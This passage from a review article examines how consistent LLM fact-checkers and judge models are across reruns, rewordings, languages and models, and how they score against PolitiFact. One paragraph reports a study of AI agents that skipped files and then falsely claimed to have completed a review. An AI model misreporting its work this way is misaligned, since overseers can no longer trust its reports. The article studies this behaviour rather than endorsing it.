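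Neither experiment used an ordered scale like PolitiFact's Truth-O-Meter, which has six ratings. A claim near any of the five boundaries between those ratings could change its rating from run to run, so the figures for two or three labels probably overstate how consistent the same models would be on the Truth-O-Meter.

### Models that judge other material

Researchers also use language models to grade the output of other models, and they have tested these judge models on more items and with more runs. The grading tasks differ from fact-checking, but in both, the model reads a text and picks from a short list of verdicts.

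Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro decide which of two chatbot answers was better. In a pilot with 50 pairs of answers, the model judged each pair ten times at temperature zero. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the pairs. The flip rate, which Ayyagari defines as the share of pairs of runs that disagree, averaged over items, was 6.4%.

In a larger test of 5,000 comparisons from Arena-Hard, a standard set of prompts, the same model had a flip rate of 4.9%. Rates for other judges ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached 9.7% on another set of prompts, so no single figure describes how consistent language models are at temperature zero. The true rates could be higher, because the platform may sometimes have returned a stored answer instead of running the model again. Ayyagari did not isolate the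 cause of the flips, and treats batching as a hypothesis.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked AI agents to review collections of files. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether agents that had skipped some files admitted it, left it out, or falsely claimed a complete review. To check the judge, the researchers had it assess all 774 incomplete reviews eight times each. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reviews, and a single verdict matched the majority of the eight 97.7% of the time.

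Consistency was much lower in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), a test of systems that look for security flaws in code written by AI. The test ran each of 26 coding prompts ten times. On average, 81% of a prompt's runs gave its most common verdict, and only about eight prompts got the same verdict every time. The code may have differed between runs, which could justify a different verdict. A fact-checking system that searches the web before answering poses the same problem, because each run may start from different evidence.

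| Study | Items | Runs | All runs agree | Another measure of the same verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayyagari, pilot | 50 | 10 | 80% | Two runs match 93.6% of the time |
| Smyth and colleagues | 774 | 8 | 91.1% | One run matches the majority 97.7% of the time |
| *Securing AI-Generated Code* | 26 | 10 | About 30% | 81% of runs give the most common verdict |

*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) reports the highest agreement. Four models at temperature zero checked whether AI-written career documents followed their instructions. One question was whether a headline began with an active verb. Over 25 runs, agreement was 99.82% and Gwet's AC1 was 0.997, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.583.

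Shergadwala calls the low kappa a statistical artefact of having nearly all the answers on one side, which is Gwet's position on the prevalence problem. But a low kappa also suggests that the models did not reliably repeat their verdict on the rare headlines that drew the other answer.

Shergadwala averaged kappa over 16 pairings of a judge with a model that wrote the documents, and set it to 1 wherever the verdicts were unanimous and kappa was undefined. The average of 0.583 includes some of these perfect scores, so kappa was even lower in the remaining pairings. Kappa was 0.874 with five runs but 0.523 when all 90 runs were pooled, while agreement stayed between 99.7% and 99.9%. This is probably because more runs gave each pairing more chances to produce a stray verdict and lose its perfect score.

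The same experiment shows that models can give the same verdict for different reasons. When the models checked whether a document stayed under 200 words, their yes-or-no answers agreed 99.6% of the time, but their explanations cited the most common word count in only 19% of runs. Similarly, a model could label a claim False ten times and give several incompatible explanations of what is wrong with it. A study that records only labels would count this as perfect consistency.

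### Flips gather on borderline items

The 5% average flip rate in Ayyagari's larger test came from a small share of the comparisons. The judge gave the same verdict every time on 87.5% of them. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, close to the 50% that coin tosses would produce.

Only 26% of these unstable items had a single dissenting run out of ten, and half split seven to three or closer. The other judges showed a similar pattern. The number of unstable items varied greatly among them, but on those items each judge's runs disagreed 34% to 40% of the time.

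Ayyagari takes wavering as a sign that two answers were close in quality, which is plausible but partly circular. The experiment with 500 claims gives more direct evidence that verdicts flip when a model is nearly undecided, because consistent verdicts coincided with a high probability for one label.

Verdicts can also vary because two labels are close in meaning, as Half True and Mostly False are. In the check by Smyth and colleagues, 69 of the 774 reviews got mixed verdicts, and 43 of those were split between two such labels, one for falsely claiming a complete review and the other for merely failing to mention the gap. The judge was much more consistent about whether the agent had admitted the gap at all.

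Lim found that human fact-checkers also disagree most around the middle of the scale. But a claim that is borderline for a model need not be ambiguous. In the experiment with 500 claims, verdicts were unstable on claims outside the model's knowledge, many of which could have been easy to judge for anyone who looked them up. When a model's verdict changes, the claim may be hard to classify, or the model may lack a fact that would settle it. Good evidence should help when a fact is missing but do little when the claim is hard to classify.

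Consistency figures therefore depend heavily on which claims the tester chooses. If a model changes its verdict on 12.5% of a set of claims, as Gemini did, a tester could lower that rate to nearly zero by adding plainly false claims, or raise it to 40% by keeping only the hard ones. People who consult a fact-checker about disputed political statements are likely to ask about the hard ones.

### What majority voting can fix

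One remedy is to run the model several times and publish the most common verdict. How well this works depends on how evenly the model's verdicts are split. The table shows how often two such votes would produce the same result on a two-label scale, if the runs are independent.

| Share of runs that give the modal verdict | Two single runs match | Two votes of 5 runs match | Two votes of 25 runs match |
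|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 70% | 58% | 73% | 97% |
| 60% | 52% | 57% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting over repeated runs corrects an occasional stray verdict very well, but it works badly when the model is almost evenly split between verdicts, as it was on many of the unstable items in Ayyagari's experiment. His results fit a simple statistical model in which some items are completely stable and, across the rest, the probability of a particular verdict is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, voting over five runs would remove only about a third of the flips, and voting over 25 runs about two-thirds. Five runs would reduce a flip rate of 4.9% to roughly 3.2%, but would take five times the computation.

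Greater consistency also doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. Suppose a model labels a false claim false on 40% of its runs. A majority vote of five runs would be right 32% of the time, and a vote of 25 runs only 15%. Voting improves accuracy when the model's most common verdict is correct and reduces it when that verdict is wrong. It would not have changed Claude Opus 4.7's verdicts when the model was given the full study and the detailed prompt, because all three runs already agreed, including on the false claims it labelled Correct.

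Totals over many items are more consistent than individual verdicts, because stray verdicts in opposite directions tend to cancel out. Smyth and colleagues repeatedly drew one of the eight verdicts for each review at random and recalculated the share of misleading reviews. In 95% of the draws, the share was between 80.5% and 81.7%. Ayyagari found that Gemini produced the same top five of ten chatbots in every run, even though its verdicts on individual answers changed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose verdicts varied more, even the top three differed between at least half of the pairs of runs. A researcher estimating how many of 1,000 claims are false may therefore need only one run per claim, but this canceling out doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether a particular claim is false.

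A vote also hides its margin, since the published label is False whether nine of nine runs or only five return that verdict. PolitiFact's panels of three editors hide split votes in a similar way, but editors can bring different knowledge, while runs of one model share the same training and usually the same mistakes. Publishing the count alongside the verdict would show the margin. Five runs are enough to reveal most near ties, since a claim with a 60–40 split produces at least one dissenting verdict 91% of the time, compared with 41% for a 90–10 split.

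Voting over runs made at the same time can't protect against later changes in the evidence or the model. If all five runs use the same misleading page, the vote repeats the page's error, and a search next week may produce a different result. After an update, the model's most common verdict on a claim may also change. Ayyagari found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, ranked about five of 45 pairs of chatbots in opposite order, even when their verdicts were pooled over many prompts and ten runs. He had planned a similar comparison for Gemini, but the older version became unavailable on the platform during the study.

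## Reworded, negated and translated claims

Two fact-checking outlets rarely word a claim identically, so a model given the same prompt several times has an easier task than the outlets had. Rewording the claim between runs comes closer to the outlets' situation, although their verdicts also came from different people.

### Five changes to one claim

The table shows five ways to test a model with the claim about a congressional pay raise that Snopes and PolitiFact both checked. On a two-label scale, the claim is false.

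| Test | Example | Consistent verdict | Would a model that always answers False pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "In 2022, Congress voted for a 21% increase in its members' pay" | Unchanged | Yes |
| Negation | "Members of Congress did not vote themselves a 21% pay raise in 2022" | Reversed | No |
| Conjunction | "Canberra is the capital of Australia, and members of Congress voted themselves a 21% pay raise in 2022" | False, because one part is false | Yes |
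| Translation | "En 2022, los miembros del Congreso de Estados Unidos votaron subirse el sueldo un 21 %" | Unchanged | Yes |
| Persona | The original claim, from a user who says she is a retired nurse in Ohio | Unchanged | Yes |

Only negation reveals that a model always answers False, because negating a claim should change the verdict, while rewording or translating it should not. A tester therefore needs negated claims as well as reworded or translated ones.

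The negation and conjunction tests work best with two labels. PolitiFact often gives one rating to a statement that contains several claims, and it might well rate the conjunction Half True. A model that did the same would be following PolitiFact's practice, so its answer wouldn't be a contradiction. PolitiFact rated the pay claim Mostly False, but its definitions don't require it to rate the negation Mostly True instead of True.

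It is hard to make sure that a paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original claim. Under the annotation guidelines in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), two wordings differ in meaning if any possible evidence would support one but not the other. By this rule, even changing "20% better" to "20.0001% better" makes a new claim. The rule is good but hard to apply. The same guidelines treat "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as equivalent, although only the second describes a method that wins most comparisons and loses a few. If a test includes such pairs as paraphrases, a model that correctly gives them different verdicts will look inconsistent.

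### Separating the effect of wording from noise

Weng and colleagues call what remains after they subtract run-to-run noise the excess flip rate:

excess flip rate = flip rate after rewording − flip rate on identical reruns

Suppose a model labels a claim True on 90% of runs and a reworded version True on 60%. The labels from one run of each will differ 42% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). The labels from two runs of the original differ 18% of the time, so the excess is 24 percentage points.

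This figure includes the extra noise from the new wording, since two runs of the reworded claim differ 48% of the time. Subtracting the average noise of the two wordings, 33%, leaves an excess of only 9 points. This smaller excess measures only the shift in how often the model answers True, and it always equals the square of that shift, here (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09.

A small excess can therefore hide an important change. If rewording lowers the share of True verdicts from 60% to 40%, the most common verdict reverses, yet the excess is only 4 points by either method. A tester who runs each wording several times could also report how often the most common verdict changes.

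Weng and colleagues reworded the safety policy that a judge model applied, not the material it judged, which in fact-checking would be like rewording the definitions of the ratings. They rearranged sentences, replaced phrases such as "must not" with "is prohibited from", or moved exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the original meaning. The table adds the excess to the rerun rate to show what the uncorrected figures would have been.

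| Model | Flips on identical reruns | Flips after rewording | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 7.9% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 8.7% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 5.5% | −0.8% |

Most of GPT-5.4-mini's flips were noise, while nearly all of Gemini 3 Flash's came from the rewording. Without the correction, these two models and DeepSeek-V3.2 look about equally sensitive to wording. Gemini's excess leaves out 153 reworded cases in which its output was malformed. Counting all of those as flips would raise the excess to 26.6%.

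The negative result for GPT-5.6 Sol may be partly an artefact, because Weng and colleagues compared reworded runs with a majority verdict but compared identical reruns with each other. A model that gives its most common verdict 90% of the time differs from a majority of three on 12% of runs, whereas two single runs differ from each other 18% of the time. Subtracting the rerun rate from flips measured against the majority therefore removes too much, by up to half the rerun rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's true excess could be as high as 2.4%. The problem barely affects Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5, whose verdicts varied little between identical reruns.

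Rerunning an identical prompt mostly changes verdicts on borderline cases, but rewording also changed verdicts on clear ones. Depending on the model, 18% to 43% of these flips came from meaning-preserving rewrites of cases that human annotators considered clear. For any two models, both flipped on fewer than a fifth of the cases where at least one did, so the cause seems to lie more in the individual models than in the cases.

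In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) found much higher flip rates on a different task. Four models labelled each rule as either checkable by a fixed procedure ("logs are retained for twenty-four months") or needing judgement ("the disclosure is adequate"). Rhodes then put neutral wording around the rules. The table shows how often each model contradicted its own label. Rules are contested if the four models had disagreed on the label, and clear if they had all agreed.

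| Model | Contested rules | Clear rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 27% |

These rates count a rule as flipped if any restatement changed its label, so they would rise with more restatements and are not comparable with Weng's. They also include random variation between runs, but this probably explains only a small part of Opus's and GPT-4o's flips on contested rules, because when Rhodes reran the original prompts months later, Opus repeated 99.0% of its labels and GPT-4o repeated 97.2%.

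The type of rewording also mattered. When another model freely paraphrased the rules, GPT-4o's rate on contested rules was only 15%, while Sonnet's rose to 25%. A tester who tries only one style of rewording could easily misjudge which model is more stable.

### Negation and conjunction

Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, turned the rules of logic into tests that need no answer key. If f(p) is the model's verdict on claim p, then a consistent model satisfies

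f(not p) = not f(p)

f(p and q) = f(p) and f(q)

The facts came from knowledge graphs, databases that store each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The models' average consistency rose from 0.74 to 0.88 after further training on such facts. The models, which included Llama 2 and Gemma 2B, were small and are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, gives an example in which the largest Llama 2 model accepted both the statement that something is an organism and the statement that it is not.

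Ghosh and colleagues negate a claim by replacing its object instead of adding "not", so "Canberra is the capital of Australia" might become "Sydney is the capital of Australia". This works only when the original claim is true. Changing 21% to 12% in the claim about congressional pay produces a second false claim, and a model that answers False both times is right. Published fact-checks mostly concern false claims, so a tester who uses them has to add "not". The result can still be ambiguous, because some readers will take "did not vote themselves a 21% pay raise" to imply that Congress voted for a raise of a different size.

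Noise lowers these scores too. A model whose modal verdicts are perfectly logical, but which gives them on only 90% of runs, will pass the negation test 82% of the time. It will pass the conjunction test on two true claims only 75% of the time, because three noisy verdicts have to be consistent with each other. A score of 0.74 could therefore reflect faulty logic, noise or both, and a tester needs identical reruns to tell them apart.

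### Translation

*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) tests 1,500 simple true and false claims in several languages, including German, Polish, Portuguese and Turkish. The method doesn't sample an answer. It reads the scores that the model assigns to True and False as the next word, which avoids the noise from random sampling. It then measures consistency in one direction:

directional consistency = share of claims judged correctly in English that the model also judges correctly in the other language

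Suppose a model judges 80 of 100 claims correctly in English and 60 of those 80 correctly in Turkish, and the 20 claims it gets wrong in English are also wrong in Turkish. Its verdicts match on 80 claims, but its directional consistency is 75% (60/80). The measure excludes errors repeated in both languages and claims judged correctly only in Turkish, so a tester who cares about stability itself should also report raw agreement.

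*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) addresses the related problem that a model can become more consistent simply by becoming more accurate. It proposes comparing consistency separately for pairs of answers that are both correct, both incorrect, or split. This is useful for open questions, where two wrong answers can differ. But two wrong true-or-false verdicts on the same claim always match, so the comparison adds nothing for them. A tester could instead calculate how much agreement to expect from accuracy alone. If a model is right 80% of the time in each of two languages and its errors are independent, its verdicts will match on 68% of claims (0.8² + 0.2²). A higher match rate would mean that the model tends to be wrong about the same claims in both languages.

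Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested how well LLMs fact-check claims when given evidence, using 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian. Corrupting the evidence reduced accuracy more in languages with less training text. Machine-translating the Greek and Romanian claims into English closed much, but not all, of the gap.

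Shah measured accuracy, not whether verdicts matched across languages, but the gap in accuracy between two languages gives the minimum share of claims on which the verdicts differed. If a model judges 80% of a set of claims correctly in English and 65% of the same claims correctly in Greek, its verdicts must differ on at least 15% of them. A service could make its verdicts more uniform by translating every claim into English first, at the risk of translation errors.

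Changing the evidence can affect a model's accuracy far more than changing a claim's wording. When Shah edited the evidence to make it misleading, the English accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, fell from 80% to 17%. A test of translation or paraphrase therefore has to keep the evidence the same.

### Who is asking

Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency AI*, asked 19 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as vaccines and inflation. They repeated each request with descriptions of 100 fictional users who differed in age, sex, occupation and other details. Software scored how similar in meaning the answers were, with 1 as the maximum. The models' average scores ranged from 0.79 for Mixtral 8x7B to 0.91 for Grok-3. Answers were least similar on the job market (0.79) and most similar on the leaders of the G7 countries (0.90).

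These scores don't show how often a user's identity would change a verdict. A model can give a nurse and an economist two different lists of facts about the job market, all of them true. Conversely, similarity software may rate two contradictory statements as close because their wording is almost identical. The scores also include the variation that would occur if the same user asked twice. Banyas and colleagues left the temperature at its default, so some of the differences between users are probably noise.

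A persona test for verdicts would give the model the same claim with different user descriptions, repeat each combination, and calculate the excess flip rate. The tester would have to choose claims whose meaning doesn't depend on the user. "The minimum wage went up this year" can be true for someone in one state and false for someone in another, so a model that accounts for the user's location should answer them differently.

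A fact-checking test should also count refusals, because leaving them out could hide a model that gives a verdict to some users and refuses others. In the *Consistency AI* experiment, 3.9% of requests had no valid answer after the first round of attempts, and 78.7% of the missing answers concerned the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Banyas and colleagues excluded the 108 requests that still had no answer after further rounds.

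### Consistency as a sign of confidence

If an unstable verdict suggests that a model lacks knowledge, a stable one might suggest that it can be trusted. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, used this idea to decide when a model should search for evidence. They told the model to assume that a claim was true and write several explanations, then to assume it was false and write several more. A second model estimated the probability that each explanation from one set contradicted each explanation from the other:

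reasoning consistency = 1 − average probability of contradiction

Wang's example is the false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If a model that can correctly identify the capital still names Canberra when told to assume the claim is true, its explanations will agree and its score will be high. If it follows the instruction and argues for Sydney, its score will be low. Vague explanations can also score well, because they rarely contradict anything.

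The system combines this score with the probability the model assigns to its verdict. If both are high, the model answers without searching. If the model is certain but its explanations conflict, the system searches for evidence on the point in dispute. If both are low, it runs a longer search.

To test the scores, Wang and colleagues grouped claims by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of verdicts that were correct. If a model is 90% confident on a group of claims and correct on 70% of them, the error is 0.20. Across five models and three sets of claims, reasoning consistency had an average error between 0.11 and 0.30, compared with 0.20 to 0.47 when the models stated their confidence. Reasoning consistency alone had the smallest error in nine of the 15 comparisons and the combined score in five, although Wang and colleagues recommend the combined score.

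A score can have a small error of this kind and still fail to identify the wrong verdicts. If a model is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, this error is zero, but the confidence doesn't show which verdicts to doubt. In most of Wang's comparisons, the combined score was better than stated confidence at ranking correct verdicts above incorrect ones, so it carries some information about individual claims.

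No such score can detect a belief that is both firm and false. If a model has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital, its explanations may all name Sydney. Rhodes ran into this problem when trying to use consistency to separate checkable rules from those needing judgement. A model extracted the same facts five times. Its extractions were perfectly consistent for nine of 13 checkable rules and five of seven that needed judgement, and consistency separated the two groups no better than chance.

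Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* that consistency can accompany more mistakes. They asked each of ten models to produce something with a stated property, then to judge whether its output had that property. In one test, each model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answered it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.40 on this test and 0.89 when models judged their own examples of a concept.

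Mancoridis and Hitzig compared these scores with a collection of medical mistakes that physicians had validated. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for their medical knowledge. With only ten models, the relationship is uncertain, and removing one of the 12 consistency tests weakened it substantially. Part of the relationship could also arise because some models tend to approve of whatever is in the prompt. They would accept their own output and might accept a mistaken diagnosis too. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict where the mistakes would occur.

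Inconsistent verdicts are more informative than consistent ones. If a model labels both a claim and its exact negation True, one verdict must be wrong, and a fact-checking service can send the claim to a person without knowing which. A model that passes every test in this section can still be wrong, so the service has to check its verdicts against evidence.

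## Models compared with one another and with published verdicts

Two models can each give the same verdicts every time they are asked and still disagree with each other. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving the same claims to five models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. Users of Lenz, a fact-checking service, had submitted the claims since May 2026. Lenz's software rewrote each claim in neutral language, and all five models received that version.

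All five models could search the web. Each wrote a few sentences of analysis, chose a verdict (True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False), and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. All five gave a usable verdict on 997 of the 1,000 claims.

| Largest gap between any two of the five verdicts | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 365 | 37% |
| One step | 400 | 40% |
| Two steps | 123 | 12% |
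| Three steps | 75 | 8% |
| Four steps (True against False) | 34 | 3% |

The verdicts were therefore two or more steps apart on 23% of claims. Ordinal alpha was 0.77, just below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.8.

Lenz's headline figure is that the five models failed to reach a unanimous verdict on 63% of claims. Studies of human fact-checkers compare only two outlets, so agreement between pairs of models is a closer comparison. It ranged from 49% of claims (Gemini and Sonar) to 76% (Gemini and Grok), with an average of 63.5% across the ten pairs. Chance agreement is about 31%, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of roughly 0.47. Lim's comparison of PolitiFact with the Washington Post, which also used a five-step scale, found 64% agreement and a kappa of 0.47.

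The match is partly luck, because the two sets of claims were very different. Nearly half of the models' verdicts were True, a label that fact-checkers seldom publish. But the headline isn't evidence that two of these models disagree more often than two newspapers do. The 3% rate of polar disagreement also shrinks when only two raters are compared. Five verdicts form ten pairs, and at most six of those pairs can be polar, so a random pair of models gave opposite verdicts on no more than 2% of claims.

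Kosta Jordanov is the chief executive of Lenz, which sells fact-checking and benefits if people distrust a single chatbot's answer. Lenz has published the claims, verdicts and code, so others can check the counts. Claude Fable 5 returned no valid answer on 145 claims, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, supplied nearly all of the missing verdicts, so the Fable 5 column includes verdicts from both models.

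Each model judged each claim only once, so these results can't show how much of the disagreement is noise, meaning random variation between runs of the same model. If all five models had the same most common verdict on every claim, each would have to give a different verdict in about a fifth of its runs for pairwise agreement to fall to 63.5%. The repeated-run experiments on fact-checking found less noise than that, but they used fewer labels and no live web search. Noise probably explains some of the disagreement between models, but not most of it.

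### The ends and the middle of the scale

At least three models agreed on a verdict for 885 claims. Whether the other two joined them depended heavily on which verdict it was:

| Majority verdict | Claims | All five models agreed |
|---|---|---|
| True | 502 | 54% |
| Mostly True | 129 | 5% |
| Mixed | 30 | 7% |
| Mostly False | 76 | 11% |
| False | 148 | 51% |

Models, like human fact-checkers, disagree most in the middle of the scale, partly because they use the scale differently. Gemini labeled 83% of claims True or False, while Sonar did so for only 43%. Even if these two had ranked all the claims from most to least true in exactly the same order, they would have agreed on only about 51% of labels, given how often each used each label. That is barely more than the 49% observed.

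The models ranked some claims differently. On "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world", Gemini answered True, Sonar and GPT-5.6 Sol answered False, and the other two answered Mostly True. The disagreement may be about whether slavery is illegal in a country that no longer recognizes ownership of people but has no law punishing it. Other wide splits concerned obscure facts, such as whether a lossless copy of a little-known album exists. The models could not answer that they lacked evidence, so a model that found none still had to pick a label. Jordanov and colleagues defend this by arguing that a refusal gives the user no result.

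The first version of *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, May 2026) reported a split on 67% of claims. The fall to 63% doesn't show that models have converged, because the first version used different claims and models. It also asked for a single label, with no explanation, from True, Mostly True, Misleading and False. The choice of labels affects the result so much that this alone makes the two versions not comparable.

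"Misleading" fits awkwardly on a scale from true to false, because a statement can be both accurate and misleading. In the discussion of kostaj's *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, Simon Willison pointed to the claim that all almonds are grown in California. Four of the models rated it False and one rated it Misleading, which counted as a split in the study.

### Stated confidence

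The models gave 76% of their verdicts a confidence of 9 or 10. They agreed on confidence much less than on verdicts, with an alpha of 0.44. Gemini gave a 9 or 10 on 96% of claims and Claude Fable 5 on 50%, so the same number means different things from different models. Gemini never used any number from 2 to 7 but gave 24 of its True or False verdicts a confidence of 1, so it may sometimes have used the scale in reverse.

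Confidence is more useful when all five models report it. Verdicts were two or more steps apart on only 3% of the 451 claims where every model gave a confidence of at least 9, but on 54% of claims where the lowest confidence was 6 or less. Someone who asks one chatbot, though, sees only one of the five numbers, and it is usually high. The pattern is also tied to which verdicts the models gave, since they were most confident when they answered True or False, the verdicts they tend to agree on anyway.

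### Whether disagreement proves error

Lenz collected no human verdicts, so the study cannot measure accuracy. Jordanov and colleagues argue that it still sets a lower bound on error. If each claim has one correct label, and the most common verdict is always correct, then at least one model was wrong on 63% of claims, at least two on 39% and at least three on 11%. If the most common verdict is sometimes wrong, the models made more errors.

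The arithmetic is right, but it depends on each claim having only one correct label. The researchers concede that some claims may reasonably fit more than one. If True and Mostly True are both defensible for a claim, five verdicts divided between them contain no error. The published counts are enough to recalculate the bound under looser assumptions:

| Neighbouring labels that may all be defensible for one claim | Claims with at least one wrong verdict | Minimum share of all verdicts that are wrong |
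|---|---|---|
| One | 632 (63%) | 23% |
| Two | 232 (23%) | 5% |
| Three | 109 (11%) | 2% |

Many claims are plainly true or plainly false, so allowing two labels for every claim is too generous, but allowing only one is too strict for claims near a boundary. The share of claims guaranteed to have an error is therefore between 23% and 63%, and the range can't be narrowed further from this study. In May, Jordanov was more careful and called at least one of the conflicting verdicts "label-inconsistent" rather than wrong.

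A lower bound also leaves out every error that all the models share. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) looked for such errors in company filings, where four systems searched for certain debt thresholds. Other language models read a sample of the filings in full. When all four systems had reported a threshold, these models found one in 138 of 140 filings. When all four had reported none, these models found one in 16 of 220. The paper estimates that the four systems together missed one in eight of the filings that stated a threshold. Fact-checking models could fail in the same way if they all searched for evidence, found none and called a true claim False.

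### Fifteen models scored against PolitiFact

Measuring accuracy requires a reference verdict. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used PolitiFact's verdicts. The researchers gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024, along with the name of whoever made each claim. The models chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answered "Not enough information".

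The main score is macro F1, which combines two measures for each label:

precision = share of the model's uses of the label that match PolitiFact's

recall = share of PolitiFact's uses of the label that the model matches

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the six labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. This stops a model from scoring well by favouring the most common label. PolitiFact rated 31% of these claims False, so a model that always answered False would agree with PolitiFact on 31% of claims, more often than GPT-4o did without evidence (27%). Its macro F1 would be 0.08, compared with 0.26 for GPT-4o and about 0.16 for random guessing.

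| Model | Claim only | With web search | With six PolitiFact summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | Not tested | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| o1 | 0.38 | Not tested | 0.91 |

Without evidence, models that reasoned before answering did only slightly better than the others. Web search helped OpenAI's models greatly, while Google's got slightly worse and almost never cited a source. The summaries in the last column greatly improved every model's results. DeVerna and colleagues had a language model condense more than 24,000 PolitiFact articles, and for each claim their software retrieved the summaries that seemed most relevant. They conclude that models are held back by a lack of the right information, not by how they reason about it.

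### Judgement or retrieval of the answer

That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The database also contained the article about each claim in the test, and the matching summary was among the six retrieved 98% of the time. A model could score well just by recognizing that summary and copying its verdict. A useful control would have been a program that returned the top-ranked summary's verdict without using a language model.

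In the experiment, most of the models could apply an existing fact-check to the claim it covers, which is valuable when old rumours come back. The results don't show how the models would judge a claim that nobody has checked.

Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, came closer to testing judgement. They took evidence from 13,106 PolitiFact articles and removed the sentences that stated the verdict. The remaining evidence raised macro F1 by 10 to 20 points on a 100-point scale, while DeVerna's summaries raised GPT-4o's score by 64. The two experiments used different models and labels, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the gain in DeVerna's experiment came from seeing the verdict. Sahitaj's models still had help, because a journalist had already decided which facts mattered.

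The same problem affects the web-search scores. GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers, and it chose the same label as PolitiFact on 77% of claims. In Lim's study, the Washington Post matched PolitiFact on 64% of claims, with one fewer label to choose from. The model's agreement was probably higher because it had read PolitiFact's verdicts.

Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on claims PolitiFact had checked. They removed PolitiFact's pages from the search results to make the models less likely to find its verdicts. But other outlets may have checked the same claims, and news stories may repeat PolitiFact's verdicts. Lenz's researchers asked four of their five providers to block Lenz's website, but Google's search tool had no such setting. The site still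 appeared among the sources in 39 of 5,000 runs, and in ten of those the model cited Lenz's verdict on the claim it was judging. Lenz did not block other fact-checkers, whose articles may have made the models agree more.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes legitimate research from contamination, where a model finds the test question together with its answer. In fact-checking, whether finding a published fact-check counts as contamination depends on the purpose of the test. People who ask a chatbot about a rumour want it to find a good fact-check if one exists, but testers who want to know how the model would handle a new rumour have to keep that fact-check away from it.

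Asking models about a claim before and after a fact-check is published can show how the fact-check affects their answers. The British fact-checking organization Full Fact tested versions of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT this way in 2026. Several first said that an AI-generated picture of the Earth was a real photo from a space mission. After Full Fact published its article, Grok and one Gemini model used it to correct their answers, while two other Gemini models repeated the error. A published fact-check can therefore make models disagree if only some of them find it or rely on it.

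Models can also learn verdicts during training. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) kept only claims that were uncontaminated for all six tested models, according to several measures of text similarity. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, reached a macro F1 of 0.56.

### Newer models

The models in DeVerna's test are now old. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, many of which came with images or videos. The search tool left out pages published after each claim. Each claim had a score from −1 (unacceptable as presented) to +1 (acceptable). The researchers also grouped these scores into three or seven labels.

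| Model, with web search | Match on three labels | Match on seven labels | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 61% | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 67% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 23% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 38% | 0.84 |

Without search, Claude Opus 4.6 matched only 62% of published verdicts when using three labels. The best recent models are therefore much better than GPT-4o at finding and using evidence, even when they cannot access the published fact-check.

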